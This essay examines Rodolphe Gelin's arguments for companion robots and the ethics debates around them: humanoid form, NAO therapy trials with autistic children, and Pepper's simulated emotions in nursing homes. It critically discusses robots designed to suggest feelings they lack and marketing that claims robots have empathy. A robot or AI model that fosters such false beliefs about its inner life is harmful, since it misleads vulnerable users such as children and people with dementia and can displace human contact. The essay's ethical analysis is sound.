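# Rodolphe Gelin on the ethics of social and companion robots

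## Gelin, his robots and the case for a human shape, 2008 to 2013

Rodolphe Gelin (born 1965) is a French roboticist who for about ten years held senior research posts at Aldebaran, the Paris company that made the robots NAO and Pepper. Both are humanoids, robots with roughly human features such as a head, trunk and arms. They are also social robots, which interact with people through speech, gesture and other social signals. Aldebaran's long-term aim was to make a companion robot, a social robot that shares someone's daily life and provides company as well as services. From 2012 on, Gelin argued in public that people, including those who are old or ill, could reasonably live with such machines. He was not neutral, since his employer sold the robots, but he made concessions that a salesman would have avoided, and he knew in detail what the machines could not do.

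### From the CEA to Aldebaran

Gelin worked on robots to help people with physical impairments well before he worked on humanoids. He earned an engineering diploma from the École des Ponts et Chaussées in 1988, added a postgraduate degree in artificial intelligence, and spent twenty years at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission. According to the biography in ActuIA's *Rodolphe Gelin*, he worked there on controlling mobile robots for industry and medical rehabilitation, and led teams in robotics, virtual reality and cognitive science. Goldsmiths, the London college, lists two books by him under the English titles *Robot, Friend or Enemy?* and *How can Reality be Virtual?* Most of what he has said in public about robots concerns the question in the first title.

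Gelin joined Aldebaran in December 2008 according to Goldsmiths, or in 2009 according to ActuIA, a difference that may be only weeks. His job was to run projects shared with universities and other firms, above all Romeo, a tall humanoid meant to assist elderly people. The biography in The Disruptory's *An Interview with Aldebaran Chief Scientific Officer Rodolphe Gelin*, from May 2016, gives the first Romeo project (2009–2012) 12 academic and industrial partners and a budget of €10 million. Romeo 2, a four-year sequel that started in 2013, had 14 partners and €20 million. Goldsmiths counts 18 partners in Romeo 2, all French, but the two figures may date from different times.

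Gelin became Aldebaran's chief scientific officer at the end of 2015, after the Japanese group SoftBank had taken the company over. He no longer works on companion robots. According to the Indian university UPES's *Rodolphe Gelin*, he has worked at the carmaker Renault since 2019 as an expert in deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) for connected and self-driving vehicles. He was still there in September 2024, when Artefact's *Rodolphe Gelin* (2024), a conference listing, included him as a speaker on trusted AI. Aldebaran went into receivership in 2025.

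### What the robots could do

Bruno Maisonnier (2012) wrote that he founded Aldebaran in 2005 to produce humanoids that would live alongside people. NAO came out in 2008. It stands 57 centimetres tall and has 25 motorised joints, two cameras and four microphones, and its early versions ran for about an hour on a battery. It can walk, speak, recognise a face, grasp small objects and play football slowly. Aldebaran Robotics advertised that NAO could hear a speaker two metres away and pick out a whole sentence or just a few words from it.

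The robots worked less smoothly in practice. In January 2011 Gelin took a NAO to a model flat at the Institut de la Vision, an eye-research centre in Paris, where a small group was planning tests for Romeo with an anthropologist present. NAO mimed a rider on a trotting horse and clapped when Gelin guessed the sport. It then failed to register his next answer, though he repeated it several times. When an occupational therapist asked if the robot was deaf, Gelin said it was.

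Romeo was then a prototype about to be assembled. Its designers intended it for blind and partially sighted people as well as the elderly, and the group in the flat asked which appliances it might one day operate, such as the refrigerator, the washing machine or the entry phone. Pepper, which followed in 2014, is about 1.2 metres tall, with a head, arms, a tablet on its chest and a wheeled base. Aldebaran promoted its claimed ability to sense people's moods, and by 2016 Carrefour supermarkets and French railway stations had used it.

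In 2012 the companion robot was still an ambition. The roboticist Jean-Paul Laumond put the number of NAOs built by about 2012 at nearly 2,000, and many of them were in universities and laboratories. Gelin told a reporter for UP' Magazine that the company wanted to build "more a companion than a servant". Others in France started from the idea of a servant. At the Broca hospital in Paris, the physician Anne-Sophie Rigaud was coordinating Robadom, a study of how a "butler" robot at home would affect the mood and mental functioning of older people with cognitive problems. Rigaud's *Impact d'un Robot « Majordome » à domicile sur l'état psychoaffectif et cognitif* describes the study.

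### The case for a human shape

Gelin set out his reasons in May 2012, in a talk at the Annales des Mines, a French publisher of journals on industry and public policy. He began with the home, where door handles, stairs, switches and shelves are placed to suit the height, reach and stride of a human body. A robot with roughly that body can in principle use the home as it stands. Any other shape means altering the home or buying a separate machine for each job.

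Gelin then considered the person living in the house. People have to speak to a companion robot, and most feel foolish talking to a box. He claimed that body language makes talking to a robot acceptable. A head that turns towards the speaker and arms that move with the words give people the cues they are used to getting from a listener.

These arguments are independent of each other. The argument from the home is about mechanics, and its weak point was visible in the model flat the year before. The Aldebaran engineer who inspected the rooms liked the smooth floor but worried that a robot might take the thin coloured lines across it for obstacles. He approved of the table and chairs because their legs reached the ground, and a robot would fail to see furniture without a clear outline and bump into it. He also discussed with his hosts what they would have to adapt. A human outline suits a human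 home only if the robot also has something close to human sight and balance. Motors were a problem too. In 2016 Gelin told the interviewer Byron Reese, in *Gigaom Talks with Rodolphe Gelin about Robotics*, that no available motor could match the strength, force and speed of human muscle.

Sales did not support the case for a humanoid either. CERNA, the French commission on research ethics in digital science, reported in *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014) that manufacturers sold 4 million personal robots in 2012, at a few hundred euros each, and that three quarters of them were vacuum cleaners. Gelin could fairly have answered that a vacuum cleaner does one job, while he was talking about a machine that does many. That answer supports a human shape for some later, much better robot, but it did little to justify one for the robots of the day. When Aldebaran brought out Pepper, it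 kept the head and arms but dropped the legs, so Pepper could not climb stairs, the best example of why a robot in a human home would need a human body.

Pepper kept the parts of the human shape that matter for conversation, and here the evidence supports Gelin's case better. The NAO in the model flat fidgeted at intervals because its programmers did not want people to see an object doing nothing. An earlier version also talked unprompted, complaining of boredom, until Gelin got tired of it. It had no command for "be quiet". The occupational therapist had never been near a humanoid before, but within minutes she was talking about it in the voice adults use for small children. When the others switched it off, she exclaimed that it had died, then laughed at herself. She was a professional at a technical meeting, and nobody had tried to fool her. A body may not be necessary for any of this,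 though. Smart speakers came onto the market two years after Gelin's talk, and millions of people now talk to a cylinder without embarrassment. A body seems to add more to people's warmth towards a machine than to their willingness to talk to it.

Gelin said in the talk that NAO's charm was marketing, but well-intentioned marketing. There is a decent argument for this, since a useful machine that people find repellent helps nobody, and making it likeable is therefore part of making it useful. But charm works just as well for a machine that is not useful, and a buyer cannot inspect the maker's intentions. In 2012, NAO misheard its own director of research, so a good part of what people liked about it must have been the charm. In *Qu'en est-il vraiment des robots*, Laumond (2016) was harsher. He called it an imposture to let people think that robots might have empathy, and laid part of the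 blame on the ambiguous attitude of some professionals in new technology, without naming a company.

Gelin defended human likeness only up to a point. He told Reese that robots should look like robots; NAO, Romeo and Pepper have a human-like figure, but nobody would mistake them for people, and SoftBank had no interest in artificial skin. This addresses the most basic worry, that a user might take a robot for a person, and the therapist in the model flat knew that it was a robot.

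### CERNA and the question of usefulness

The most considered French response to human-shaped robots came from CERNA, a commission set up to advise researchers by Allistene, an alliance of digital science research bodies that includes the CNRS, Inria and the CEA. CERNA has no power to license or forbid a product. In January 2014, its president, Max Dauchet, asked bluntly whether it is taboo to build robots that resemble humans (Dauchet, 2014).

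The commission answered no that autumn, but it put the burden of proof on researchers. CERNA warned that a robot that imitates living things can blur the line between itself and a human being and play on emotion in a new way. It said researchers should therefore ask what purpose the resemblance serves beyond the technical feat, and people from several disciplines should evaluate its effects, especially if the robot will be near children or frail people. CERNA added that the android form stirs up disproportionate fears and hopes, which media announcements amplify, and that roboticists have a duty to correct them because they know the real state of the art.

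The documents do not record Gelin taking part in this. He is not among the commission's members, the six people in the working group that prepared the robotics report, or the nine people the group heard. One of those nine was Jean-Christophe Baillie, listed as Aldebaran's scientific director. Gelin's link to CERNA is that he worked for Aldebaran, whose products raised the questions the commission considered.

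Gelin's 2012 talk meets half of CERNA's standard. He gave two reasons for the human shape, both about use, but did not evaluate its effects.

### Paro, the walking stick and Gérard Dubey

People argued most about robots' effects on the old and the ill, and their usual example was Paro, a Japanese robot in the form of a baby seal. It has white fur, and it moves and makes small cries when someone strokes it. Care homes give it to people with dementia. Gelin presented the disagreement over Paro as one between two cultures. In his account, Westerners worry that giving a confused old woman a mechanical toy to cuddle harms her dignity, while the Japanese answer that calming a patient is not degrading.

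The Japanese answer is strong when the alternative is distress or a sedative. But it does not fully address the worry that the people caring for a patient may start to treat her as a child, even if the robot calms her. Whether that happens must depend a good deal on whether staff sit with her and the seal or leave her alone with it. The split between East and West also looks too simple. In 2016 Gelin told The Disruptory, "Even in European countries, people are happy to interact with robots." He said they arrived nervous about their jobs or about physical contact, saw how limited the robots were, and ended up asking for more intelligence. However, they were mostly passers-by in shops and stations, not patients.

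Paro poses another problem for Gelin. If a robot seal that doesn't speak can comfort people, providing comfort doesn't justify giving a robot a human shape. Gelin needed the humanoid for a companion's other tasks, conversation and services.

At the same event, the sociologist Gérard Dubey criticized the idea of assistance itself. He objected that assistive robots can confront people with their own decline and crowd out human contact. Both objections apply even when the robot works well. A robot that never fails to fetch someone's glasses or keep track of their pills constantly reminds them of what they can no longer do, and the better it works, the easier it becomes for other people to stay away.

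Gelin came close to a reply in his talk when he compared the robot to a walking stick. People first carried a stick, he said, because it was pleasant to walk with, and those who later needed its support already had one. A robot might enter the home in the same way, because it was pleasant to have around, and take on more as its owner could do less. People don't adopt a care device before they need it, but they might adopt a likeable robot, which also explains why he would want a companion more than a servant and why the robot's charm mattered to him.

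This is a good but partial reply to the fear of being confronted with decline. Much of the humiliation of an aid comes on the day it arrives, and the presence of a robot that has been in the home for years is no sign of decline. But the comparison requires people to get the robot while they are still well, and Romeo's intended users already needed help. Unlike a stick, a robot that gives reminders also tells its owner every day, in a friendly voice, that they have forgotten their pills again, however long they have had it.

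The comparison with a walking stick does not help with the question of human contact. A stick helps its owner get out and meet people, and it gives relatives no reason to visit less. A talking robot is different because of the body language Gelin recommended. If that makes the robot acceptable company, a family or a short-staffed care home may let it replace human company. Gelin could have replied that many old people have no visitors to lose, or that a robot that fetches things leaves a carer free to sit and talk. Both may be true in particular homes, but they depend on what relatives and managers do with the time they save, which a robot designer cannot control.

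Finding out whether a robot reduces visits and care from other people would require counting both over a long period, before and after the robot arrived. Gelin could not yet offer such evidence. In May 2016, four years after the talk, he told The Disruptory that his team was about to test its robots with elderly people, leaving each robot with one person for several days. That is long enough to show whether someone tolerates the robot, but hardly long enough to show whether the family has begun to visit less often.

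## NAO with autistic children, from 2012 to today

Autism affects how people communicate and relate to others, and many autistic children struggle to read facial expressions. In 2012 Gelin argued that NAO suited these children partly because its face does not move. Some people find the fixed face unsettling, but Gelin claimed that it reassures autistic children because they have no changing expression to work out. He added that they can still follow the robot's gestures and imitate them.

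The eye-tracking experiments described by Le Blob, a French science site, support part of this. Autistic children looked readily into a robot's eyes, but not into a human partner's. They also clearly preferred cute, playful robots and paid a lot of attention to the face and its expression, which is a problem for Gelin's explanation. A robot may be easier to look at because it is simple and predictable, or because it resembles a toy, and its frozen face may have little to do with it.

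Gelin told The Disruptory in 2016 that Aldebaran had never imagined using NAO with autistic children, and that researchers who specialised in teaching them had the idea and tested it successfully. He concluded that a manufacturer cannot think of every use for its product, and that users and developers will invent the robot's role. Researchers at the French telecoms company Orange credit the idea of using NAO this way to psychologists at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. Their work led Aldebaran to release a set of autism programs, Ask NAO, in 2013, and a tablet to control them in 2015.

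The surprise was smaller than Gelin suggested. In the late 1990s, about ten years before NAO went on sale, Kerstin Dautenhahn, a robotics researcher in Britain, had proposed that a robot could act as a "social mediator" for autistic children. A SoftBank employee also told the Orange researchers that Maisonnier had deliberately built NAO as a platform and left others to find uses for it.

Gelin's lesson is still sound, but it is uncomfortable because it means that a maker cannot foresee every bad use of a robot either. CERNA had asked researchers who imitate a human appearance or voice to consider the effects, even outside the uses they had designed the robot for. By 2013 Aldebaran was no longer leaving autism work with NAO entirely to others, as it had a manager in Boston running an autism business unit.

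### How a session works

That manager, Olivier Joubert, described a session to Walsh Matthews and Tsala Effa (2013) in *Entretiens*, a pair of interviews in the journal *Interfaces numériques*. NAO gives the child an instruction or asks a question, and the child answers. NAO encourages the child if the answer is right. If it is wrong, NAO offers a hint, and the child can repeat the exercise as often as needed. NAO records the results automatically, which saves paperwork but also raises questions about children's data.

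An educator stays with the child throughout. Joubert said that because the robot does the repeating and record-keeping, the educator can concentrate on what the child understands and where the child needs help. He described NAO as primarily an educational tool for therapists and educators to supervise, and said that work with autistic children required extra precautions.

This division of labour is attractive because a robot does not get tired of asking the same question. But it works only if the robot can hear the child and tell a right answer from a wrong one, and NAO had trouble hearing Gelin. The review *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research* lists inaccurate speech recognition among NAO's weaknesses and notes that the robot still depends on human control when working with children.

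### What French care staff found

In the late 2010s the Orange researchers studied seven French day hospitals and care centres that used NAO with autistic children. The staff worked with it in different ways, but they all thought it could attract and motivate the children. Many were also angry about what they had bought. Some spoke of a "big lie" or a "sham". A child psychiatrist said the team had come down to earth after a Star Wars fantasy. A specialist teacher complained that he could walk into class every day for eight years and NAO would never say he looked worried.

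NAO's autonomous programs were nearly useless with these children. The robot responded only to someone standing directly in front of it and understood only clear pronunciation, which was difficult for children who had come for help with communication. Staff therefore had to program it in advance, and some called it a puppet or a big tape recorder. At one centre, a computer scientist estimated that a fifteen-minute session took two hours of programming. Staff can reuse programs, so the work should decrease over time, but this is much less relief than Joubert had described.

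They also judged the child's answers themselves rather than leaving this to NAO. Some did so because NAO judged badly. Others thought only a carer who knew the child could decide what to expect of them on a given day. SoftBank's designers accepted the point and said they had designed the tablet to give therapists more control.

Many of those interviewed thought NAO appealed to children because it does not judge them, which differs from Gelin's explanation. A psychologist said that the robot itself is not therapeutic, only the way people use it. If so, the results of a trial of NAO depend as much on the therapist as on the robot.

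### The controlled trials

A Dutch trial shows how much the therapist can matter. In *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 73 autistic children aged 3 to 8 to three groups. Pivotal response treatment is a behavioural therapy that uses a child's interests to prompt communication and teaches parents to do the same at home. One group of 25 received it over 20 weeks. Another 25 received it with NAO, which the therapist controlled, taking part in the first 15 minutes of each parent-child session. The remaining 23 received the clinic's ordinary care.

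Parents and teachers filled in the Social Responsiveness Scale, a 65-item questionnaire about a child's everyday social behaviour. When treatment ended, the groups did not differ significantly. Twelve weeks later, parents in the NAO group reported clearly larger gains than those in the other groups. The difference was 0.88 standard deviations against the same therapy without the robot and 0.87 against ordinary care. Researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large. Teachers reported no difference between the groups at either point.

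Parents knew whether their child had worked with a robot, which could have biased their answers. Clinicians who did not know this also assessed the children. Psychiatrists found no significant difference between the groups in overall functioning, but on a standard test of autism symptoms, 64% of the NAO group moved to a milder category, against 14% of those who had the therapy without NAO and 22% of those in ordinary care.

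That last result is the trial's best evidence for NAO, but only one therapist had learned to run the robot, and she was one of the study's two lead authors. The benefit from NAO therefore can't be separated from any benefit that came from her. The results on contact with people are also mixed. Parents saw a change at home, but teachers saw none at school. When a therapist without a robot tried to draw the children out, those who had worked with NAO spoke up on their own no more often than those who had received the same therapy without it.

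Di Cara, La Fauci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children*, reported a more striking success in Sicily. The study included 37 children aged 4 to 12 who had very little speech. Nineteen had speech therapy with NAO and 18 had standard speech therapy, all in 12 weekly sessions of 45 minutes. Assessors who did not know which therapy each child had received then gave the children an Italian language test. Averaged over the parts of the test, about two and a half times as many children improved with NAO as without it.

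This figure counts the children who improved but doesn't measure how much they improved. The statistical test also compared the two groups' results on the parts of the language test as if those results were independent, although the same 37 children produced all of them. This makes the result look more certain than it is. Children in the NAO group went from 6.8 to 16.7 requests per session, but the team did not count requests in the other group. It also did not test whether the children spoke more at home or at school, or whether the gains lasted.

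Larger trials published later in 2025 found no such advantage. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reported two trials from DREAM, a European project that used NAO. Both trials targeted imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person). In a clinic, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 sessions of either robot-assisted or conventional therapy. In schools and homes, 63 slightly older children had five sessions with a simpler set-up or standard treatment. In both trials the robot-assisted children did as well as the others but no better, though in the clinic they were significantly more engaged. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) lists SoftBank Robotics, NAO's maker, among its affiliations, so the company had a part in the project.

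Equal results are good news if the robot keeps a bored child in therapy or lets a school offer exercises it could not otherwise staff. But if a therapist has to be there anyway and a colleague has spent two hours programming the robot, the clinic has paid more for the same outcome.

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) pooled five randomised trials of social and communication skills, with 151 autistic children. Three of the trials, including the Dutch one, used NAO. The average effect was 0.45 in favour of the robots, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the data fit anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, so Gelin's word "successfully" in 2016 was too strong. Kim and Jeon concluded that robots should support care by people, not replace it.

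*Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* summarises a trial in which Zheng and colleagues used NAO to train joint attention in 20 children aged roughly one and a half to three. Some improved and others got worse, a difference that an average can hide. The team concluded that such systems may not suit every young autistic child.

None of these trials compared a fixed face with a moving one, so none tested Gelin's explanation. All five trials that Kim and Jeon pooled used humanoids, so they cannot show whether a human shape helps. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students*, a more favourable review, includes a Dutch study in which 65 children with autism or Down syndrome worked with a robot dog and became better at regulating their emotions. Children need a humanoid to practise copying gestures, but they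 may not need one for much else.

### CERNA's recommendation and the question of consent

Recommendation IVI-4 of CERNA's 2014 report requires researchers whose projects bring children and robots together to ask how the interaction affects the development of the child's emotional capacities, especially in early childhood. The commission noted that embarrassment and empathy emerge in a child's second year and that children begin to absorb the norms of the people around them in their third, which is about the age of Zheng's participants.

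The Dutch and Italian teams measured social skills, symptoms and language, so their results do not answer CERNA's question. Fifteen minutes a week with NAO probably has little effect on a child's emotional development. Di Cara and colleagues suggest also using the robot at home for extra practice, supervised by parents or tutors, which would make the question more pressing.

Parents consented for the children in Sicily, and the researchers also asked those aged 6 to 11 to agree, in speech or in writing. The intention was good, but a minimally verbal child, whom clinicians define as one using fewer than about 20 intelligible words or phrases, answers more clearly by turning away from the robot than by filling in a form. The therapists watched for fear and discomfort and saw none, and every child finished the course. However, the trial admitted only children who would attend regularly, and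 excluded those with severe aggression or self-injury.

Consent also depends on the child knowing what NAO is. A child psychiatrist interviewed for the Orange study said that some autistic children do not really grasp that the robot is not speaking on its own, and found this ethically questionable. Colleagues elsewhere replied that the children could see the commands coming from a computer and that NAO moved too stiffly to fool anyone. A speech therapist had the children program NAO themselves, so that they controlled it. That is a better answer than relying on the robot's stiff movements, which engineers are trying to fix.

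Many autistic adults object to the behavioural therapy on which much of this work draws, because they argue that it rewards children for acting as non-autistic people expect. A robot could make that worse because it can repeat an exercise endlessly. The skills the Dutch therapists taught did include asking for help and protesting, and learning to protest benefits the child, not just the adults around them. But neither the Dutch nor the Italian team reported asking the children what they thought of NAO.

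### Dependence, and taking the robot away

CERNA warned that attachment to robots might lead to dependence on machines at the expense of human contact, and noted that researchers had done few long-term experiments. Joubert conceded to Walsh Matthews and Tsala Effa that there was a risk of "hyper-addiction", but answered that people have free will and no obligation to interact with a machine. That is a poor answer for a child whom adults have sat down in front of a robot, and Joubert's insistence on supervision was a better one.

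The French staff did not think they could prevent the children from becoming attached to NAO, so they tried not to encourage the belief that it returned the attachment. They took the robot out of its box and put it back while the children watched, and said it was in its box, never that it was asleep. Joubert had described the company's art as creating "the illusion of life", and these carers were trying to limit that illusion.

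Children could be hurt when they discovered that NAO was not acting on its own. A psychomotor therapist told the Orange researchers about a boy who often cuddled NAO, then lost interest when he understood that a tablet controlled it. "He wanted a partner," she said. The staff had been honest with him and he did not become dependent, but he was still let down.

There is little evidence about what happens when the robot is permanently removed. In the Dutch trial, the parents gave their favourable ratings 12 weeks after the last session, so any gains seemed to last without NAO. The researchers did not report whether any of the children missed it. If Gelin was right that autistic children value NAO because it is always the same, losing it could be hard on them, and therapists would do well to prepare them for the last session from the start. Therapists cannot prepare them in this way for a breakdown,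 and Aldebaran's receivership in 2025 made it less certain that a broken robot would be repaired.

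## Pepper, simulated emotion and attachment, from 2014 to today

Carers who used NAO with autistic children tried to limit the illusion that it was alive, but something close to that illusion was Pepper's main selling point. SoftBank presented Pepper in June 2014 as "the world's first personal robot that reads emotions". Payne (2014), in *Aldebaran CEO Bruno Maisonnier’s speech at Pepper introduction event*, quoted Aldebaran's description of Pepper as a robot that did not clean or cook but could converse, recognise people's emotions and react to them. Within days, Hawes (2014), in *Pepper the emotional robot may just make you angry*, doubted that it would live up to this.

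A robot that does no housework has to be good company to be worth having. Gelin therefore had to defend simulated emotion, meaning words, gestures or tones that suggest a feeling the machine does not have.

### What Pepper detects and what it displays

CERNA divides human emotion into a physiological expression, an inner feeling and a behaviour. It says engineers can give a robot the ability to show signs of emotion, recognise such signs in people, and take them into account when choosing what to do. A machine can do all this without any inner feeling. CERNA admits it is stretching the language when it writes of robots "expressing" emotions.

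To detect emotions, a robot first records a person with cameras and microphones. According to *The phenomenon of attachment to ‘social’ robots* (2024), by COMETS, the CNRS ethics committee, software then analyses the person's voice, gestures and facial expressions, and interprets them as fear, desire or impatience. This interpretation may be wrong, since people also smile out of politeness and frown at bright light. COMETS cites studies warning that there is no solid evidence that machines can read emotions at all. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Il faut tracer une limite claire entre l’humain et le robot*, a scientist who took part in CERNA's work explained that wrinkles make old people's smiles hard to detect, because expressions vary so much from one old face to another.

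The program then picks a response. Gelin gave examples in a talk to a parish in Auteuil, Paris, on 14 January 2017. The examples here come from an audience member's summary in *Le robot, ami de l'homme ?* (Fresnel, 2017), so the wording is not Gelin's. When the robot meets someone it knows who is smiling, it flashes the lights in its eyes instead of saying that it is pleased. If the person looks sad or worried, it suggests talking to a big sister who always gives good advice, instead of continuing to ask what is wrong.

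Those examples concerned NAO, which Gelin had brought with him. Npochinto Moumeni and Mourey (2021), in *Intérêt en EHPAD du robot émotionnel Pepper dans les troubles neurocomportementaux*, describe similar behavior in Pepper, which they tested in French nursing homes. They gave the robot a list of aggressive words. When a resident used one, Pepper said it had not quite understood. If the same person repeated the word, Pepper asked them to please not use nasty words, because they were not nice. The program was only counting repetitions, but a listener could easily take the second reply for hurt feelings.

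Gelin told Reese in 2016 that a robot does what its programmer has told it to do. He also said that a machine would become conscious only if a human designed it to be, and he doubted that there would be any point in designing one. His first claim is open to dispute as a general rule, since programs that learn from data do many things that nobody wrote into them, but it was a fair description of a robot whose reproaches came from a list.

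### Whether simulated emotion deceives

The answer depends on what counts as deception, and *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a research review, sets out several rival definitions. For the philosophers Sorell and Draper, a robot deceives only if its design makes someone believe it is a real human or animal. For Matthias, it is enough that the robot suggests a mental or emotional ability it lacks. Coeckelbergh argues that deception arises from the interaction between the user, the robot and the setting, so the same machine may deceive one person and not another.

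Gelin's safeguards satisfy Sorell and Draper. His robots were plainly robots, and according to Fresnel, in Auteuil he ruled out on ethical grounds giving one a realistic copy of a real person's face. But the safeguards do not satisfy Matthias, because eyes that light up when a friend smiles suggest a joy the robot does not have. By Matthias's definition, most of what SoftBank advertised about Pepper was deceptive.

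Gelin's 2016 book with Olivier Guilhem, Aldebaran's legal director, apparently addressed this directly, though his two interviews that year did not. This account of the book relies on a reviewer's paraphrase. According to Dolbeau-Bandin (2018), in *Rodolphe Gelin, Olivier Guilhem, Le robot est-il l’avenir de l’homme ?*, a social robot will detect our emotions so that it can respond suitably. It has no emotions but simulates them, and it will do so better and better, until people come to believe that it loves them back. Part of this may be the reviewer's gloss, because the same passage cites other writers. If the passage does reflect the book, Gelin, who was Aldebaran's chief scientist, and Guilhem expected users to be mistaken about their robots' feelings, and increasingly so as the robots improved.

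The book also discussed fears that robots would manipulate people or become the "gravedigger" of social relations. Gelin and Guilhem attributed these fears to a dramatic imagination, explained what the machines could really do, and recommended curiosity and openness. This was reasonable advice about the robots of 2016. Gelin joked in Auteuil that each robot still needed two people beside it to work properly, so robots had created more jobs than they had destroyed. But reassurance based on robots' clumsiness stops being valid as robots improve, as the book apparently predicted.

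CERNA had taken a stricter position a few months after Pepper's launch. In recommendation IVI-6, it tells researchers to be careful in what they say about robots' emotional capacities, because a robot's expression of emotion, in the human sense, is *un leurre*, a decoy. In IVI-2, it asks anyone aiming at a near-perfect likeness of a living being to consult an ethics committee, which would not have troubled Gelin. IVI-1 is more awkward for him, because there CERNA asks whether arousing emotion is relevant and necessary to the robot's useful functions. The answer is plainly no for a surgical robot, but the question is circular for Pepper, because company was its function and a maker can always reply that company requires some warmth.

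The psychiatrist Serge Tisseron criticized the marketing of Pepper, which SoftBank's chief executive had called a robot with a heart. Tisseron told Le Quotidien du Médecin that it had no more heart than a washing machine. He argued that empathy means accepting another person's freedom, and that what roboticists call artificial empathy is a simulation of affection that reassures us and encourages us to buy the machine. He said the slogan that an emotional robot has empathy was a lie.

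Tisseron was right about the slogan, and what Gelin told Reese supports him. His point about motive is less convincing, because a soothing manner can help sell a robot and also calm a frightened patient. Tisseron accepted this when he welcomed hospital robots that ask patients how they are. He objected to people forgetting what the machine is and whom it serves. Gelin knew the argument and cited Tisseron's book on artificial empathy in 2017, when he wrote about a robot that assists an elderly person at home. He urged designers to be aware of the ethical and safety problems of humanoid companions and proposed ways to prevent them.

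One of his former colleagues, Jérôme Monceaux, was less cautious. Monceaux co-founded Aldebaran and later started another robot company, Spoon. In Deutsche Telekom's *Interview with Jérôme Monceaux, developer of Pepper and Nao*, he said he wanted to make a robot that "gives the sensation that we exist for it", not a conscious one. Nobody exists for a robot as they do for a friend, so he was openly describing what Matthias calls deception.

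The degree of anthropomorphic deception matters more to a designer than whether there is any. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) sorts robots by how human their words make them seem. A cleaning robot that asked people to move because it was "just a poor cleaner who has to do its job" is at level 2, because the plea implies an inner state. Another robot said it would like to party with the user once it had vacuumed the kitchen, which puts it at level 3 because this implies selfhood and a relationship. A Pepper that ran an experiment under a hidden operator's control also reached level 2. It said "I" and "my" but never claimed to feel anything. By this measure, Gelin's preference for lights over speech was sensible, because a flashing eye hints at a feeling without implying any promise about the future.

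### Whether knowing better prevents attachment

The evidence mostly suggests that attachment, an emotional bond with the robot, does not come from a mistake about what robots are, so honesty probably would not cure it. In April's *Le robot, mon ami ?*, the transcript of a debate held soon after France's first Covid lockdown, Tisseron described American soldiers who worked with bomb-disposal robots, each little more than a box on tracks with an arm and a camera. Some soldiers became depressed when their robot was damaged. Others asked for military honours for a destroyed machine, or insisted on getting the same one back, with the same serial number, whatever the repair cost.

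Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist who works on detecting emotions, objected that the soldiers' machines were remote-controlled objects, not robots. Her objection makes the example stronger, because the soldiers were driving the machines themselves and had nothing to be deceived about. CERNA noted that people also grow fond of robot vacuum cleaners, although nobody built them to be loved. In an experiment described in CNRS News' *The Challenges of Social Robotics* (2017), elderly people interacted with a robot called Emox while researchers in a control room directed its behaviour. Véronique Aubergé, who studied such relationships, thought that attachment to a robot might in some cases help restore bonds between people.

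COMETS concludes that people who know they are dealing with a machine still tend to form a bond with it. It recalls Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot Eliza more than half a century ago to imitate a psychotherapist. Some of the students who helped him tended to think that the program really understood them. In a footnote, COMETS adds that researchers who design such machines seem to be protected by their knowledge of how the machines work. These two observations are hard to reconcile unless protection requires a great deal of knowledge.

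In some cases, knowledge did end an attachment. The boy who gave up cuddling NAO had learned how that particular robot worked, rather than a general truth about robots. Gelin hoped his planned trials with elderly people would lead to that kind of learning. He told The Disruptory that they would have time to understand what a robot can and cannot do. Devillers also wanted the public to try the robots, though mainly so that people would stop being afraid of them. Such trials are a better idea than a warning label, but they may not work as intended, because several days with a robot are also long enough to become attached to it.

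### When attachment does harm

In the talks and interviews from these years, Gelin did not say at what point attachment becomes harmful, but his examples imply one. In Auteuil he described a household robot that is asked to find a lost salt cellar and places it where the person will see it and can pick it up, instead of handing it over. Together with the advice to talk to a big sister, this suggests that designers should make robots that leave people doing what they still can and send them back to other people, which Fresnel summed up as helping without replacing.

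The rule is good but harder to follow than it sounds, because a company that earns money from the time people spend with its product has little reason to send them to their sisters. Gelin's own example of a family visit shows how easily a likeable robot breaks the rule. On a grandmother's birthday, the parents kiss her, but the children run to NAO with their coats still on, to tell it their latest feelings and ask how she has been. The children were asking a robot about a woman standing in the same room, which is close to the loss of human contact that Gérard Dubey had feared, though Fresnel told it as a charming scene.

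In recommendation IVI-3, CERNA asks researchers working on emotional robots to consider how their work might affect users' ability to socialise. Under IVI-5, any robot that may create attachment must have a design and evaluation plan that involves several disciplines and potential users. Gelin's trials with elderly people would have met part of that requirement. Dolbeau-Bandin complained that Gelin's book paid too little attention to what users want, which might be mental stimulation or just a reassuring presence.

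### Pepper against a soft toy

Npochinto Moumeni and Mourey's trial is the most direct evidence on Pepper's use with the kind of people Gelin had in mind. It ran from November 2019 to April 2020 in two nursing homes in the Val-de-Marne, just outside Paris. The participants had Alzheimer's disease and averaged 12.2 on a standard 30-point test of mental function, on which they had to score below 24 to take part. Each was to spend three weeks with Pepper and three weeks with a 50-centimetre-tall soft toy animal, in random order, with a week's break in between.

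Sessions lasted 20 minutes and took place about three times a week, mostly when a resident was shouting, wandering, refusing food or completely withdrawn. Pepper greeted residents by name, sang, danced, led gentle exercises and offered hugs. The researchers filmed the sessions and timed what the residents did.

| Average minutes per 20-minute session | Pepper | Soft toy |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy | 6.7 | 18.4 |
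| Wandering | 4.5 | 18.2 |
| Anger and aggression | 3.7 | 16.2 |

The differences are very large, but there are good reasons not to take them at face value. The toy did nothing, except in some exercises for which the team hid a Walkman inside it to give instructions. Npochinto Moumeni and Mourey themselves call the gap foreseeable. They describe the trial as single-blind, but the residents and anyone timing the films could tell Pepper from a soft toy. The three averages for the toy add up to far more than 20 minutes, so they presumably come from different sessions or residents.

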